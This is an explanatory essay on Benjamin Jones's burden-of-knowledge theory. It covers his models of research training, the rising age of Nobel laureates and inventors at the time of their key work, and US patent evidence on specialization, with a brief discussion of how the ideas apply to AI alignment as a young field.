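# The Burden of Knowledge and the Length of Research Training, in Established Sciences and in AI Alignment

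## How accumulated knowledge could lengthen a researcher's training

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that a newcomer to a field must learn before adding to it. Economists who study innovation use the idea to explain why researchers in many established sciences start independent work later than their predecessors did, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. More time spent studying leaves less time for discovery. It is less clear how the idea applies to fields too young to have accumulated much knowledge, such as AI alignment, where some people publish after a few months of mentored work.

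In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2005) observes that people must reach the research frontier, the edge of what a field knows, through education, and that this frontier moves. One generation can easily leave its machines and buildings to the next, but not its knowledge, because each person absorbs information at a limited rate and has limited time to do it. Newton wrote that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

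An independent contribution here means new work whose question and method the researcher chose, rather than work a mentor assigned. *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (US National Academies, 2018) uses a slightly broader definition, under which researchers are independent if they are free to define the problem or choose the approach, even if they belong to a large consortium or lack separate funding.

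The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), in its *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, defines a research doctorate as one that requires an original intellectual contribution, usually a dissertation, and does not mainly prepare people to practice a profession. For people who completed science and engineering doctorates in 2024, the center's table *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* gives a median of 5.6 years from entering the doctoral program, 6.8 from entering any graduate school and 8.0 from the bachelor's degree. In computer science, the median from entering the doctoral program is 5.7 years. Some of this time is not training, if training means the years spent learning before independent work begins, because the dissertation is itself supposed to be original.

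AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much of it deals only with how systems behave, because scientists still largely don't understand what goals, if any, today's systems have.

### When to stop training

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, reduces the problem to one researcher and one decision: how long to train before starting to produce. The researcher picks the training time E that makes lifetime output as large as possible:

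$$\max_E \; f(E)\int_E^T g(a)\,da$$

Here f(E) is the productivity that E years of training give a researcher. Training is counted from birth, so E is also the age at which training ends and output begins. The function g(a) represents everything else that affects output at age a, such as natural ability and health. The integral adds up g(a) from age E to T, the end of the researcher's life.

A little more training changes the product in two ways. It raises f, and it cuts a slice off the front of the career. The best stopping point is where the gain and the loss are equal, which is the first-order condition of the problem:

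$$f'(E)\int_E^T g(a)\,da = f(E)\,g(E)$$

The left side is the benefit of a little more training, which is the extra productivity, f′(E), multiplied by all the ability the researcher still has ahead. The right side is the current output the researcher gives up by studying. Someone who never trains produces nothing, because f(0) is zero, and someone who trains until T has no career left, so the best choice lies in between.

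If ability stays constant over the career, the condition is that training should stop once another year would raise yearly output by a smaller percentage than the share of the remaining career it uses up. With 32 working years ahead, another year of study is worthwhile only if it makes the researcher at least roughly 3 percent more productive. If people do their best work young, study in the early years must raise productivity by more, because it displaces those years of work.

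Jones's simplest version of f is a step function, in which a researcher can do nothing new until they have learned a certain set of skills. Suppose a field has three foundational skills, each takes two years to learn, and students begin at 22. Independent work starts at 28, and a career that ends at 60 has 32 productive years. If a discovery then adds a fourth skill that every later student must spend two years learning, independent work starts at 30 and the career shrinks to 30 productive years. Stopping at 28 wouldn't help, because three skills are no longer enough to reach the frontier. Each later researcher loses about 6 percent of their productive years, and their lifetime output falls unless work at the new frontier is at least 7 percent more valuable per year.

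Real fields are less strict than Jones's step. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares scientists to foragers who strip the ground around their camp and have to walk further every day. Unusually tall foragers can still pick fruit near the camp that everyone else had to leave, just as an exceptional mind may find something new in an area that others consider exhausted. In the essay's example, the land near camp is 99 percent bare and the land three hours away is half bare. A weaver who has only two hours a day to forage must stay near camp, and collects 2 points' worth of food. A full-time forager who walks three hours and then gathers for nine collects 450, or 225 times as much. At a fresh camp, the full-time forager would have collected only six times as much as the weaver. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same as in Jones's step,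 because people with little time to train lose far more than their proportionate share as the frontier recedes.

Both accounts put all the learning before all the research. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) instead models researchers who do both throughout their careers. Each researcher has a level of knowledge and, at random moments, either moves up a step alone or copies a colleague who is further ahead. When everybody can see who is ahead, the leaders innovate and the rest copy, and the community's speed grows only with the square root of its size. A hundred times as many researchers advance only ten times as fast, so the share of activity that goes into innovation drops to a tenth. The model is theoretical and has no data behind it, and it concerns learning over a whole career rather than initial training. Still, it implies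 that learning time can rise simply because more researchers are at work, regardless of how much knowledge they inherited.

### Why longer training is not enough evidence

That is one of several ways in which training could lengthen while the frontier stays where it was. Longer lives are another, because a higher T increases the integral and makes more study worthwhile. Jones doubts that this explains much, since American men aged ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few great achievements come after that age. Training could also lengthen because of signaling. Where research depends on large grants, a longer apprenticeship may build a reputation while teaching little. Teaching may also have become less efficient, though Jones thinks the decline would have to be implausibly large to explain the trend. Finally, in the market model of Jones's 2005 paper, education rises with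 the rewards of innovation, even if the frontier does not move.

To separate these causes from accumulating knowledge, Jones adds breadth of expertise, meaning how much of a field's frontier one person has mastered:

E = bD

D is the distance to the frontier and b is the researcher's breadth along it. A chemist may become an expert in synthesizing metal alloys (a small b) or both alloys and organic compounds (a larger b), and learning both takes longer even if chemistry has not changed. Rearranging the equation gives D = E/b.

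The length of training alone doesn't show whether D has risen, so we also need to know b. Suppose mastering the whole frontier of a field would take 12 years and researchers typically master half of it, so they train for six. A generation later they train for eight. If they now master two-thirds of the frontier, D is still 12 and the extra two years went into breadth. If they master only two-fifths, D has risen to 20. When people train for longer but master a smaller share of the frontier, mastering all of it must take longer than before. Longer lives or bigger rewards would give people a reason to study more, but not to learn a smaller share of their field. A longer wait for a job or a grant wouldn't reduce that share either.

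The inference has two weak points. First, D is measured in years of training, so it reflects how hard a field's knowledge is to learn, not how much of it there is. If a field's explanations got worse, its students would take longer to train and probably specialize more narrowly, and E/b would rise without any new results. Second, b is hard to measure. Jones used the size of inventors' teams as one proxy, reasoning that narrower people need more partners. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) gives grounds for caution about that proxy. From a sample of nearly 48,000 articles in six fields, it estimates that teams grew by 37 percent between 2010 and 2022, while the range of topics within a paper narrowed slightly. The breadth of established authors, reconstructed from their publication histories, hardly changed. It rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to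 1, with a margin of error that includes zero. Twelve years is a short window, and everyone in this comparison had at least three earlier works, so the result doesn't cover newcomers. It does mean that larger teams are poor evidence of narrower people unless other evidence supports the same conclusion.

### Responses to a longer climb, and ways to shorten it

A researcher who faces a larger D can train for longer, which leaves fewer productive years, or specialize. Specializing keeps training time down but leaves more ideas that the researcher cannot carry out alone. Jones notes that chemists in every specialty have to understand valence and molecular structure, so specializing can shorten only the training beyond this common core.

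Specialists can fill the gaps in their knowledge by working in teams. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin, who did, took it on. In Jones's market model, assembling a team takes no effort or money. Real team members have to find one another and coordinate, so specialization is probably a harder way to deal with the burden of knowledge than the model implies.

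D can also fall. Jones allows that new ideas may replace or simplify old ones, leaving the next generation with less to learn. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called large changes of this kind paradigm shifts. The standard example is quantum mechanics, whose arrival coincided with a fall in the age at which physicists did their best work. In the four-skill example, a theory that made two of the skills obsolete would lower the age at which independent work starts from 30 to 26.

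Better teaching would do something similar without any change in the science. Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that much of the work of reaching the frontier in a field like mathematics is unnecessary, and that researchers mistake it for a measure of progress. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so a little effort saved by the author creates a great deal of work for readers. Olah and Carter call the accumulated shortfall research debt. They expect any young idea to carry some, much as early prototypes do in engineering, but see a problem when the field never clears it. Clearing it is hard because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can demand as much understanding as the original discovery, and because few institutions count such work as a research contribution. The essay contains no measurements, so how much of D is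 research debt remains an open question.

Tools may also shorten training by doing work that researchers would otherwise have to learn to do. If software took over the fourth skill entirely, independent work could start at 28 again. Generative AI is the obvious candidate, since a scientist can now use a single interface to search the literature, write code and borrow methods from other fields. Nee and colleagues found no systematic departure from earlier trends in the breadth of papers after 2022, and no clear difference between subfields that had used AI heavily and those that had not. However, their data end in 2025, early in the spread of these tools, and measure what people publish rather than how long newcomers took to become able to publish it.

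New tools can also open up areas of research that earlier generations could not reach. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares machine learning to a cave full of mushrooms that a forager discovers right beside an old camp, since Newton and Einstein could not have exhausted the field without computers. People in such a field would be expected to make important discoveries young. The essay tries to check this but reaches no conclusion, because the winners of the top machine learning prizes tended to be older people with long careers.

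*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces concern about AI alignment to a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. But the systems that most alignment researchers now study are recent, and the field has had little time to accumulate results that everyone must master. On Jones's reasoning, that should make D small and training short. Training could still be long, however, because a young field can borrow its foundations from older ones, in this case machine learning and mathematics, and newcomers must then learn some of what those fields have accumulated. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also finds that alignment researchers often disagree about what they want to align, even before they consider how to do it. A newcomer to such a field may have few results to learn and yet need a long time to judge which questions are worth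 asking. It is therefore unclear whether a few months of mentored work can take someone to the frontier of alignment research, or only equip them to carry out a project whose question a mentor has already found there.

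## The rising age of Nobel-winning work and great inventions

If newcomers have more to learn than their predecessors did, even the best of them should make their discoveries later in life. To check this, Jones collected the ages of the 547 winners of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics between 1901 and 2003. Jones also collected the ages of 286 inventors whom two almanacs of technology credit with notable advances of the twentieth century, such as Frank Whittle (the jet engine), Virginia Apgar (a health score for newborns) and Steve Wozniak (an early personal computer). Only 7 percent of the people are in both groups, so each group is a fairly independent check on the other.

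The relevant age is people's age when they did the work, and laureates may have done it decades before the prize. The almanacs list inventions by year. For the laureates, Jones used biographies, mainly from the Nobel Foundation's website, to date the key research of all but three. Three-quarters of the cases had a single year of success. The remaining prizes honored several contributions, so Jones used the middle of the period. Using the first or last year instead gives almost the same trends.

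The midpoint can still be a poor date for an individual's work. Francis Halzen sketched a way to detect neutrinos with Antarctic ice in 1988, and the observatory that grew out of the sketch first detected high-energy neutrinos in 2013 (Fattaruso, 2026, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The midpoint is around 2000, about 12 years from either event. Such errors mostly add noise, but they could add to the trend if projects that take decades have become more common.

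The average laureate was 38.6 at the time of the work, and the average inventor was 39.0. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, which uses the dates of the prize-winning papers, has similar averages of 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine. Ages varied widely. In Jones's two groups together, 42 percent of the achievements came in people's thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after 50. Few people succeeded as young as the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote in a verse that a physicist past 30 was better dead than alive. Dirac made a major contribution at 26, and only 7 percent of the sample had a great achievement by that age.

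Jones then estimated that the average age at the time of the achievement rose by 5.8 years per century among laureates and by 4.9 among inventors. When Jones compared people within the same field and country of birth, the rise was larger, at 7.8 and 8.2 years. Great work had shifted during the century toward fields and countries where people tend to achieve young, which hid part of the rise. The year of the achievement explains only about 3 percent of the variation in laureates' ages and 2 percent in inventors', so it is a poor predictor of any one person's age.

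In an early version of the study, circulated in 2005, Jones also looked at athletes, who do not have a growing body of knowledge to master. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of people who set world records in track and field showed no upward trend. The comparison is suggestive at best, because none of these athletes was over 40, whereas 41 percent of the great scientific and technological achievements came after that age. A growing number of people in their fifties could therefore raise the average age of discoverers without affecting the athletes' ages.

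### Separating a later start from an older population

The American population was older in 2000 than in 1900. If a country has more 50-year-old researchers than before, more of its discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if researchers' ability at each age has not changed.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers aged 30 and 100 aged 50, and the 30-year-olds are twice as likely to make a great discovery. Two-thirds of the discoveries come from 30-year-olds, and the average age of the discoverers is about 37. If the number of 50-year-olds doubles, discoveries split evenly between the two ages and the average rises to 40. It also rises to 40 if the numbers stay the same but the 30-year-olds become half as likely as before to make a discovery, perhaps because many of them are still studying. We can't tell from the discoverers' ages alone whether the researchers are older overall or start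 making discoveries later, so we also need to know how many researchers there were of each age.

Jones combines the two kinds of information in one equation:

$$\Pr(a,t)=\frac{p_a(t)\,\bar{x}_a(t)}{\sum_{a} p_a(t)\,\bar{x}_a(t)}$$

Pr(a, t) is the probability that a great achievement in year t came from someone of age a. p_a(t) is the share of the population who are that age, and x̄_a(t) is their average innovation potential, or how likely they are to produce a great achievement compared with people of other ages. Jones compares the process to drawing names from a box in which the names of more able people appear more often.

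US census records supply the first ingredient, p. Jones could not easily find comparable records for many other countries, so the main estimates use only the 294 innovators born in the United States. For the second ingredient, Jones assumes that potential over a lifetime is the product of two S-shaped curves:

$$\bar{x}_a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\mu)/\omega}}\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\theta)/\rho}}\right)$$

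The left-hand curve is the share of people who have finished training and started active work by age a. It rises from 0 to 1, and μ is the average starting age. The right-hand curve is a trained person's remaining potential at age a. It falls from 1 to 0 and reaches one-half at age θ. The parameters ω and ρ set how gradual the rise and the fall are.

Jones lets μ and θ change steadily over the century and estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the innovators' observed ages most probable. The census figures already account for population aging, so it should not appear as a change in μ or θ. If people start later, those in their twenties produce fewer achievements than their numbers would predict, and the estimate of μ rises. If older people become more productive, the estimate of θ rises.

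The table gives the estimated starting age in 1900 and its change over the following century. The true change usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Innovators | Population they are compared with | Start of active career in 1900 | Change over the century, in years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born, both groups | All Americans | 24.0 | +7.8 | 3.2 |
| US-born, both groups | American workers | 23.3 | +8.3 | 3.5 |
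| US-born, both groups | American scientists and engineers | 23.4 | +8.3 | 2.7 |
| US-born laureates only | All Americans | 22.8 | +10.3 | 4.6 |
| US-born inventors only | All Americans | 22.6 | +8.9 | 5.2 |
| All countries, both groups | All Americans | 25.8 | +5.3 | 2.0 |

Jones summarizes the main estimates as showing that innovators started at about age 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. The age of greatest potential rose from around 30 to nearly 40. Every row shows a later start, but the size of the delay is uncertain. An estimated change of 7.8 years with a standard error of 3.2 could really be 2 years or 14. The smallest estimate comes from the largest sample, which is imperfect because it compares innovators from every country with the American population.

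Jones found no sign that people became more productive later in life to make up for the delay, but this finding is less secure than the late start. Jones required the right-hand curve to be above 0.9 at age 30 so that it would describe only later life. The main estimates of that curve are almost exactly at this limit, so their tiny standard errors are hard to trust. In a version that also allowed ω and ρ to change, the later decline moved back by only one year per century, with a standard error of about four years. That result is compatible with either a gain of several years at the end of the career or a loss.

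Jones estimated each cause's contribution by changing one at a time. With the population's ages fixed as they were in 1950, the change in potential raises the average age of achievement by about 5 years over the century. With potential fixed at its 1950 level, the aging of the population raises it by about 3 years. Potential therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the 8-year rise, and demography for about 40 percent. The 8-year delay at the start of careers raises the average by only 5 years because later careers hardly change. Most of the demographic effect came in the first two-thirds of the century, before the baby boomers temporarily made the workforce younger.

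### Whether longer training caused the delay

The estimates show that the change occurred among the young but do not identify its cause. An obvious possibility is that formal education ends later. Jones collected the age at highest degree for 93 percent of the laureates, and 96 percent of these degrees were doctorates. The average age was 26.5, and it rose by about 4 years per century. The rise was similar when Jones compared people in the same field and country.

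Four years is half of the estimated delay in starting active work, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the two figures do not conflict. Research positions after the doctorate may account for some of the difference. The doctorate is also an imperfect marker of when training ends. The economists Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone received theirs at 38, 41 and 44, after years of successful research. Still, among economists who later won the prize, the share who had their highest degree before age 25 fell from 32 percent before 1950 to 7 percent after.

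The age at doctorate and the age at achievement also moved together within physics, chemistry and medicine, even in the early twentieth century, when both fell in physics but not in the other two fields. The link is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence between two rising trends. This doesn't show that growing knowledge caused both, since universities that simply kept students longer could have delayed their degrees and their discoveries.

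Jones used the two world wars to study interruptions to training that researchers had not chosen. Some future laureates had finished their undergraduate but not their graduate degree when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. The interruption should make little difference after the war if people become capable of great work simply by reaching a certain age, but if they must complete their training first, they will have to make up the lost years, and their later careers may shift too.

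Laureates who were between degrees when either war began finished their doctorates about 2 years later than others. Those between degrees in 1939 also did their great work 2 to 3 years later. For 1914, the estimated delay in great work was about four months, with a standard error of nearly three years. Only 10 laureates were between degrees that year, compared with 66 in 1939, so the World War I result is compatible with no effect, a two-year delay or a much longer one. Excluding the effects of the wars hardly changes the trend over the century, so the wars did not cause it.

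The comparison has a statistical weakness because people who take longer between degrees are more likely to be between degrees in any particular year. Suppose half of all students take three years and half take seven. At any moment, 70 percent of those between degrees would be slow students, so the average gap for everyone between degrees would be 5.8 years, compared with 5 for all students. That group would look 0.8 years slower even without a war. Some of the 2-year delay could therefore be an artifact, and running the same comparison for peacetime years would show how much. Another of Jones's results avoids the problem because it selects people by age. Those who lived through either war at ages 20 to 25 were substantially less likely to produce a great achievement between 25 and 30, though the paper does not give the figures.

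Even if the whole delay is real, the wars show only that people had to complete their interrupted training, or at least obtain the degree that careers required, not that researchers in 2000 needed more training than those in 1900. Jones bases the claim that they did on the trend in degree ages and on the argument that other explanations fit the evidence less well.

### Other explanations and the choice of prizewinners

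Longer life expectancy does not easily explain why people studied for longer. It should have had broadly similar effects across fields, but physicists' ages fell in the early twentieth century. The extra years of life would also have come more than 35 years after training ended, too late to have much effect on the plans of people who give less weight to distant rewards. Jones also found no clear change in productivity at older ages, where better health or a greater value of experience should have raised it.

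Jones argues against the idea that longer training mainly builds the reputation needed to win large grants, because the age of great achievement rose substantially among economists, who have had little need for such grants. This is a reasonable objection to grants as a general explanation, but it rests on only 53 economists, and economists need a reputation for other reasons, such as getting a job. Waiting for grants may still have delayed researchers in laboratory sciences such as biomedicine.

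*The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a critical analysis of Jones's work, accepts the burden of knowledge as a compelling but partial explanation. It raises other possible causes and questions whether Jones's measures capture what they are meant to and whether the results apply more generally. The last two concerns are especially serious for a sample of prizewinners, because committees chose everyone in it.

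Nobel committees now often take decades to recognize a discovery. *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) reports that the work behind that year's three science prizes had waited between two and four decades. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) projected that, if the trend continued, the average age of physics and chemistry laureates would reach the average life expectancy by the end of this century. Researchers normally have to be alive to win, so a long wait excludes some of those who did their best work late. Someone who makes a discovery at 35 and waits 30 years receives the prize at 65, but someone who makes it at 60 would have to live to 90. Longer waits should therefore lower the average age at which recent laureates made their discoveries, and the true rise in age could be larger than Jones's estimate.

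Other features of the selection could exaggerate the rise. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) estimates that a candidate's chance of winning peaks at age 71 or 72. If committees increasingly reward whole careers rather than single discoveries, they may also cite work done later in life. Jones's main reply is that the almanacs, which list technological advances by year without involving a prize committee, show a similar trend. This is good evidence that Nobel committees did not create the entire trend, although the estimate for inventors alone is among the least precise in the table.

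The growth of teams could bias the age data for both groups. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) examined 683 papers behind Nobel Prizes and found that the average team grew from 1.5 people in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016. The number of laureates per paper stayed at about 1.1, so the share of team members who received the prize fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter. If committees tend to choose the head of a laboratory over a doctoral student, the recorded age of achievement will rise even when young researchers still do much of the work. The almanacs may have the same bias, since they also credit each invention to a named individual.

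Later data mostly confirm that laureates have become older at the time of their work, though the trend is less clear in medicine. Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, argues that picking out a laureate's most important work is subjective, and so averages the laureate's age over all the papers cited in the Nobel Foundation's scientific background documents. These documents exist for physics and economics from 1995 and for the other fields from later years. The average age was 44.1 for the 178 laureates studied, with averages of 42.0 in physics, 46.5 in chemistry and 45.1 in medicine. An older study that Bjørk cites, covering prizes from 1901 to 1950, found averages of 35.4, 38.3 and 41.9 for the same three fields.

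These differences of about 7, 8 and 3 years measure the change only roughly, because the two studies dated the work differently. The Nobel Foundation cites almost ten papers per laureate on average, and some may be follow-ups to the original discovery. But the dating method probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Bjørk compared the new ages with those for the same years in a dataset that Jones compiled with the economist Bruce Weinberg, and the distributions did not differ significantly in any of the three sciences.

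The clearest evidence against Jones comes from medicine, but it is weaker than it first appears. Akst, in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards*, describes a comparison by Robert Redelmeier and C. David Naylor of winners from 1950 to 1982 with winners from 1983 to 2015. The later group was 7.6 years older at the award but about the same age when doing the research. The two groups' prizes were 33 years apart on average, but the later group had waited almost 8 years longer for theirs, so the research was only about 25 years apart. At 6 years per century, Jones's trend would predict an age difference of 1.5 years, which a comparison of this kind could easily miss.

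Even with better dates, the prizewinners alone could not show that the research frontier has moved further away, because neither the Nobel biographies nor the almanacs measure breadth of expertise. Jones takes that evidence from patents, which also show ordinary inventors starting later.

### The cost of starting later

Jones estimates how much a later start reduces lifetime output by comparing the area under the curve of innovation potential in 1900 with the area in 2000. The area is a person's potential added up over all ages, so it represents their expected lifetime output. With the first set of estimates in the table, it falls from the equivalent of about 22 years at full potential to about 15, a decline Jones puts at 30 percent. The estimates for innovators from all countries imply a smaller decline, of roughly a quarter.

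The calculation assumes that a year at full potential was as productive in 2000 as in 1900. The model cannot test this, because it only compares people of different ages in the same year. The curve would stay the same if better instruments made everyone twice as productive, or if good ideas became harder to find at every age. Longer training may also make each later year more productive, and a researcher would need to produce about 43 percent more per year to make up for a 30 percent loss of time. The estimate also assumes that older researchers did not become more productive, which is the least certain of Jones's results. The 30 percent is therefore better read as the loss from the later start, with everything else held equal, than as a measured fall in what scientists achieve.

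Jones uses the figure to help explain a much larger decline in the output of research workers. Between 1900 and 2000, US productivity rose about 6-fold while the number of people in knowledge-producing occupations rose about 19-fold. With productivity growing at a steady rate, each worker in 2000 contributed only about 32 percent as much to its growth as a worker in 1900. Jones attributes nearly half of this decline to the later start, assuming that ordinary research workers follow the same pattern as laureates and famous inventors. Other causes would still have to cut each worker's contribution by more than half to account for the rest.

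## First patents, specialization and team size among US inventors

Jones used the US patents of ordinary inventors to study training and breadth of expertise together, and built a model of how both should change along with team size. The paper circulated in 2005, and he published a revised version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009.

### A model in which innovators choose their breadth

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics and another biochemistry. People decide at the start of life whether to take an ordinary job, which requires no education, or to become innovators. Innovators choose a point on the circle and learn everything from there to a distance b, their breadth of expertise. Someone with b = 0.25 has mastered a quarter of the circle. The frontier is equally far away at every point, at a depth D, so an innovator has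 to learn an amount bD. The simpler equation E = bD treats this amount as training time, but here it determines the cost of education:

$$E=(bD)^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent ε sets how quickly the cost rises. If it is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much. Depth depends on how advanced the economy is:

$$D=X^{\delta}$$

X is productivity. If δ is positive, technological progress leaves newcomers with more to learn, and if it is negative, with less.

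Trained innovators have ideas at random moments. Each idea needs expertise across some distance k, which may exceed the innovator's own breadth, b. An innovator with b = 0.25 whose idea spans 0.6 of the circle needs two partners, because two people of that breadth would cover only 0.5. Narrower people therefore need larger teams. Broader innovators are also more productive because they can draw on more facts and methods, and Jones assumes that their income rises with b to the power β. Income falls when many people work in the same specialty, because they duplicate one another's work.

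Innovators choose the breadth that leaves them with the most income after paying for education. At that point,

$$E=\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}R$$

where R is expected lifetime income before subtracting the cost. Education therefore takes up a fixed share of income. With β = 0.5 and ε = 2, the share is a quarter, whether the field is deep or shallow and whether the economy is rich or poor.

### When expertise narrows

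As productivity grows, so do wages in ordinary jobs. Innovators' incomes must keep pace, or nobody would choose to innovate. Since education takes a fixed share of those incomes, spending on it grows at the same rate as productivity, g. The amount that people learn, bD, then grows at g/ε, while depth grows at δg. Breadth makes up the difference:

$$g_b=\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-\delta\right)g$$

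Expertise narrows only if δ is greater than 1/ε, that is, if depth grows faster than the amount people choose to learn. The table shows what happens when productivity doubles and ε is 2, which puts the threshold at δ = 0.5.

| δ | Depth of knowledge | Amount each person learns | Breadth of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 0.25 | × 1.19 | × 1.41 | × 1.19 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | unchanged |
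| 1 | × 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |

The cost of education doubles in every row, including the one where depth does not change, because people study more when innovation pays more. A rising age at first patent is therefore compatible with a growing, constant or shrinking burden. The row for δ = 0.25 shows that people's expertise can also broaden while the burden grows. So narrowing expertise is evidence of a growing burden, but stable or widening expertise would not be good evidence against one.

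Education can cost more without taking more years, so Jones adds a version of the model in which the time spent learning is α ln(bD), where α is a constant. Because bD grows by a steady percentage, training lengthens by the same number of years every decade.

Narrower expertise also slows economic growth, because it makes each innovator less productive. In the version without training time, the long-run growth rate is

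$$g=\frac{1-\sigma}{1-\chi+\beta(\delta-1/\varepsilon)}\,g_L$$

Here g_L is population growth, σ is the strength of crowding, and χ is the effect of existing technology on innovators' productivity. With σ = χ = 0, β = 0.5 and ε = 2, raising δ from 0.5 to 1 cuts growth by a fifth. Growth would also slow if χ were negative, perhaps because earlier innovators had used up the easiest ideas. Jones cannot distinguish this explanation from the burden of knowledge using productivity figures alone, so he looks for evidence in inventors' careers.

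### Why a shallow field need not have shorter training

Jones next gives each field its own circle and depth. In the model, even people in shallow fields train for as long as everyone else.

This is because people can enter any field they like. If a shallow field offered higher incomes because it required less learning, more people would enter it, duplicate one another's work and drive incomes down until they matched those elsewhere. Everyone who starts at the same time therefore has the same lifetime income, spends the same share of it on education and learns the same amount. That amount covers a smaller share of a deeper field. If everyone learns 5 units, for example, innovators can master half of the circle in a field with a depth of 10, but only a quarter in a field with a depth of 20. An idea that spans half of the circle therefore requires one person in the shallow field and two in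 the deep one.

Six predictions follow from the model. Over time, education should rise whether or not δ exceeds 1/ε, but specialization and team size should rise only if it does. At any one time, people in deeper fields should be more specialized and work in larger teams than people in shallower fields, but have the same amount of education.

In the simplest version of the single-researcher model in *Age and Great Invention*, a researcher has to learn a fixed set of skills, so training is shorter in a field that requires fewer of them. Researchers can't use the time saved to become broader, and newcomers don't compete away the advantage of shorter training. Both models allow training to lengthen over the generations, but their predictions differ when a deep field is compared with a shallow one.

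Equal training also depends on assumptions that may fail in real fields. Jones assumes that β and ε are the same everywhere. If extra breadth is worth less in one field, people there will train for less time. Breadth also cannot exceed the whole circle (b = 1), so training ends early in a field shallow enough for a newcomer to learn all of it quickly. The model therefore does not settle whether a young field such as AI alignment should have short training. Training could be short if one person can soon master everything relevant, but not if newcomers still gain by learning more of the neighboring fields.

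Free entry is a more reasonable assumption for commercial inventors than for scientists who depend on public money. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, estimates that starting six to eight years later roughly halves the value of a scientific career to someone choosing a career who discounts the future at 10 percent a year. For inventors, a growing world market can make up for much of this loss. In a rough calculation for the years since 1975, population growth raises the value of a patented idea by 1.5 percent a year, while larger teams reduce each inventor's return by 1.1 percent a year and longer training reduces it by 0.8 percent. Basic research often has no commercial value of its own, so a larger market does not automatically raise its rewards. Where universities and grant agencies decide how many people a field can support, incomes and training times need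 not become equal.

### What happened to inventors over time

To test the predictions, Jones used the 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, about half of them to inventors living abroad. The records list inventors' names but not their birth dates. Jones searched for inventors by name and zip code on a website with the birth dates of 135 million Americans, and found a unique match for 56,281. The trend in ages comes from a smaller group of 6,541, who first appeared in the patent records after 1985 at ages 25 to 35. Jones excluded older people and earlier years because the records begin in 1975, so an inventor's first patent in them might not be the inventor's first.

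| Measure | Period | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | 1985–1999 | 0.66 years later |
| Inventors per patent, all patents | 1975–1999 | 14 percent more |
| Inventors per patent, US inventors only | 1975–1999 | 17 percent more |
| Inventors per patent, foreign inventors only | 1975–1999 | 8 percent more |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | 1975–1993 | 6 percent lower |
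| Time between an inventor's patents | 1975–1993 | no consistent trend |

The working paper's headline figure, that teams grew 17 percent per decade, applies only to patents from US inventors. Across all patents, teams grew 14 percent per decade, or 12 percent after adjusting for the type of technology, who owned the patent and whether it came from abroad. Jones's later summary gives 1.1 percent a year, or just under 12 percent a decade. That is close to the rate implied by the overall rise from 1.70 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period.

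The age trend is statistically clear, with a standard error of about 0.1 years per decade, and it appears in 29 of 36 types of technology. Jones converts it to 6.6 years per century and notes that this is close to the trends among Nobel laureates and great inventors. But the data cover only 14 years, in which the average age rose by about 0.9 years, so the similarity with trends that lasted a century may be partly luck.

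The age sample also favors people who were working independently, at least on the inventions whose patents listed their zip codes. Patents list zip codes almost only when the inventors still owned the rights at the time of the grant. Inventors owned the rights to 98 percent of the patents with zip codes but only 22 percent of all US patents, most of which already belonged to companies. The sampled inventors' other patents were much more typical, with 66 percent belonging to US companies or other private organizations, compared with 73 percent of US patents in general. Adjusting for ownership, technology and team size hardly changes the age trend. These checks are reassuring, but they cannot show whether the age at first patent rose equally fast among inventors whose employers owned all their patents.

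Population aging is another problem, because it can raise the average age even within a narrow age range. US births peaked in 1957 and had fallen by more than a quarter by 1973. Among Americans aged 25 to 35, there were therefore more people at the younger ages in 1985 and more at the older ages in 1999. A rough calculation from annual births suggests that this shift alone would raise the group's average age by about a third of a year, more than a third of the rise that Jones found. The working paper does not adjust for it.

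The age limits have the opposite effect, because they hide part of any delay. Suppose ages at first patent follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of five years. If everyone first patented a year later, the average among those aged 25 to 35 would rise by only about 0.3 years, because some people would become too old for the sample and others who had been too young would enter it. The inventors in the sample probably did start later over time, but the size of the delay is less certain than the small standard error suggests.

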